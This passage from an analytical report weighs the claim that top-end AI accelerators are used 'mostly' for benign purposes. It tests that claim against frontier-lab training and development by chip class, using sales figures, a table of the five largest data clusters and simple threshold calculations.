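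Measured by computing power or revenue, though, "all GPUs" is nearly the same class as data-center accelerators. If sales grew at the rate Epoch AI estimates, chip companies sold about 6 million H100e of accelerators per quarter in the first half of 2026. The second quarter's 12.4 million graphics cards would match that only if the average card had almost half the peak speed of an H100, and typical gaming cards have less. Gaming also brings in at most 7% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue.

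Data-center accelerators are also the widest class of chips for which the answer could depend on how frontier training is defined. Development took only about 22% of new capacity in 2025, but all of the labs' uses together took 44%, or 55% assuming a longer installation delay. "Mostly benign uses" is therefore accurate if frontier training means only final runs or development, but uncertain if it means every use by a lab.

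### The newest generation

On Nvidia's May 2026 call, finance chief Colette Kress told investors that demand for the GB300 NVL72, the company's latest rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, was "particularly strong with frontier model builders and hyperscalers". She also said that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 on Blackwell chips and was serving it on them, and that Nvidia's share of frontier AI computing was growing.

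Her remark is good evidence that frontier labs are important buyers or renters of the newest systems. But she did not say how many racks went to each group, and hyperscalers buy for many purposes. Amazon's cloud business, for example, will add more than a million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs starting in 2026. OpenAI may use some of them under its contract with Amazon, and other cloud customers may use the rest.

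A comparison with one large site gives a sense of scale. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, had 302,400 B300s on November 1, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The B300 is the chip in Nvidia's GB300 systems. At $30,000 per GPU, Nvidia's $60 billion of computing revenue in the quarter to April would correspond to about 2 million GPUs:

302,400 ÷ 2,000,000 ≈ 15%

All the B300s at one of the world's largest data centers equaled about 15% of one quarter's sales. The labs would need many such sites to take most of the production, though they already have several.

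Final training runs use a small share of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Nvidia had sold roughly 3 million GB200s and GB300s by the end of 2025 and has sold many more since. OpenAI's largest run to date, for GPT-6 Astra, used just over 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, about 3% of the number sold by the end of 2025.

For development to be most of what a group of chips does, the labs' share of the chips, multiplied by the fraction they spend on development, has to exceed one half:

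labs' share × fraction spent on development > 50%

Anthropic spent 60% of its computing on development in 2025. If all the labs did the same, they would need to hold more than 83% of the newest chips for development to use over half of them. If the labs spent 70% on development, they would need more than 71%. Such high shares are unlikely, since other model developers, advertising systems, national projects and supercomputers use Blackwell GPUs too. But labs might use their newest chips for development and serve customers with older ones, which would lower those thresholds.

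There is no good estimate of the share of the newest chips that goes to the labs for any purpose. Epoch AI's model of OpenAI can't provide one because it assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. The labs received 44% of all new capacity in 2025, which suggests that their share of the newest chips could be close to half, though it could easily be higher or lower.

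### The largest clusters

Epoch AI tracks large data centers through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. In late November 2026, it listed these five as the largest by computing power. The information about who uses them comes mostly from a separate table it compiled in June.

| Data center | Owner of the chips | Users | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 |
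| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 |

Each site's users include a frontier lab or its parent company. Together the sites have 4.85 million H100 equivalents. That is about 12% of the number running worldwide, which is roughly 40 million if the stock has kept growing at its recent rate.

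OpenAI and Anthropic are the only listed users of Abilene and New Carlisle, which hold 38% of the computing power at the five sites. To reach half, the labs need another 589,000 H100e:

589,000 ÷ 1,475,000 ≈ 40% of Colossus 2

Frontier labs use most of the computing power at the five sites if SpaceXAI and Anthropic use at least 40% of Colossus 2, even if Meta's lab uses none of Prometheus and OpenAI uses none of Fairwater Atlanta. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* names one other user, Cursor, which makes AI coding software. Cursor would have to use more than 600,000 H100e for the labs to lose their majority, even if the roughly 280,000 H100e that Google rents from SpaceX are all at Colossus 2 and none of them serve DeepMind.

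The ranking is less certain than who uses the sites. On November 6, New Carlisle was still ahead of Colossus 2 in electrical power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The list also leaves out Google, which spreads its TPUs over many sites. The largest Google site in the June table had about 310,000 H100e.

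A data center linked to an AI lab may not be used entirely for training, since Epoch AI notes that a site can run many workloads at once or be split among users. If labs use 70% to 100% of the five sites' computing power and spend 50% to 60% of that on development, then development uses between 35% and 60% of the total. The figure could be higher, because labs may prefer to serve customers from smaller sites and keep the largest for experiments and training.

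A final training run can use most of one of these sites for a time. GPT-6 Astra's GPUs amounted to about 253,000 H100e, roughly the capacity of all of Abilene from December 2025 until late May 2026. OpenAI said only that the GPUs were in Texas, but if they were at Abilene, the run could have filled the site. The five largest data centers had about 3 million H100e in total in late May, so a run of that size would have used 8% or 9% of their capacity, and five such runs at once would have used less than half.

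### Where the description holds

In the table, "holds" means that most of the class is used for something other than frontier training. Some of those other uses may still be harmful.

| Class of chip | Final training runs only | All development | Everything the labs do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All semiconductors | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| All GPUs | Holds | Holds | Holds by units, probably by revenue |
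| Data-center accelerators | Holds | Holds | Undecided |
| Newest generation | Holds | Probably holds | Undecided |
| Largest clusters | Probably holds | Undecided | Fails |

"Fails" in the last column doesn't mean that most computing in the largest clusters is harmful, since that column includes ordinary customer requests.

For a seller defending its top-end accelerators, the relevant row is the newest generation, because Nvidia sells the same B300 to the owner of a frontier lab's data center and to a company that designs drugs. In that row, "mostly benign uses" is true if only the labs' final training runs are counted against it, probably true if development is counted too, and undecided if everything the labs do is counted. The largest clusters matter more to a seller that knows which site an order is for.

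### Does inference count because it pays for training?

One reason to count a lab's inference as frontier training is that customers' payments help fund the next training run, and those payments are growing. Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly close to $45 billion by May 2026, and Epoch AI expects fast revenue growth to help Anthropic and OpenAI get a larger share of the world's computing power.

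But counting inference as training for this reason counts the same money twice. Suppose a lab receives $100 from customers and spends $40 on computing to serve them and the other $60 on computing for development. An estimate of development compute already includes the chips that the customers' $60 pays for. Adding the $40 would classify all the chips as training, even though 40% of the spending went to serving customers.

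Any profitable product can pay for training in the same way. Advertising pays for Meta's AI lab and much of Google's. If chips count as frontier training because the money they earn funds it, the chips that rank posts on Instagram count too. Adding the accelerators that Google and Meta used for their own products outside their labs would raise the share of the running stock from 38% to 48%. Gaming cards might have to count as well, because Nvidia invests some of its profits in model developers.

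Customers also did not pay for all of the labs' training. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, while its annualized revenue was about $13 billion that August, so investors must have covered much of the difference. The funding argument is more useful for predicting how much training labs will be able to do than for describing how they use their chips now.

### Can owners move chips from inference to training?

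Most accelerators can do frontier training as well as other work, so a critic could conclude that every sale adds to frontier training capacity, whatever the buyer intends.

That is true of capacity, but "mostly benign uses" is a claim about use. With the chips they had at the end of 2025, the five labs could have used at most about 38% of the world's running computing power for development. To reach that share, they would have had to stop serving customers and lose the revenue from them.

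To go further, labs would have to take chips from other paying users. Kress said that the price of renting an H100 rose 20% between January and May 2026, and that of the older A100 rose nearly 15%. Prices would not normally rise like that if many chips were idle and available. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were the main cause of higher rental prices in 2026, which suggests that labs do outbid other users for chips.

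Chips can also move the other way. SpaceXAI, for example, now shares Colossus 2 with Cursor. Because chips can be reassigned, there is reason to date any estimate of their use, since a description that was true of the chips sold in 2025 may no longer be true of them in 2028.

### Can a small share still be indispensable?

Final training runs for frontier models take only about 2% of the world's AI computing power, but top-end accelerators supply practically all of the computing for those runs. The "mostly" in "mostly benign uses" refers only to the share of accelerators that train frontier models, not to how much frontier training depends on them.

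Top-end accelerators can be essential to frontier training even when most of them are used for something else, so a seller may be right about their main use while a critic is right that frontier training depends on them. Replacing Astra's cluster with gaming cards that each had a fifth of the H100's peak speed would take about 1.3 million cards, or 11% of all the graphics cards shipped in the third quarter of 2026. In practice it would probably take even more, because gaming cards have much less memory and slower connections.
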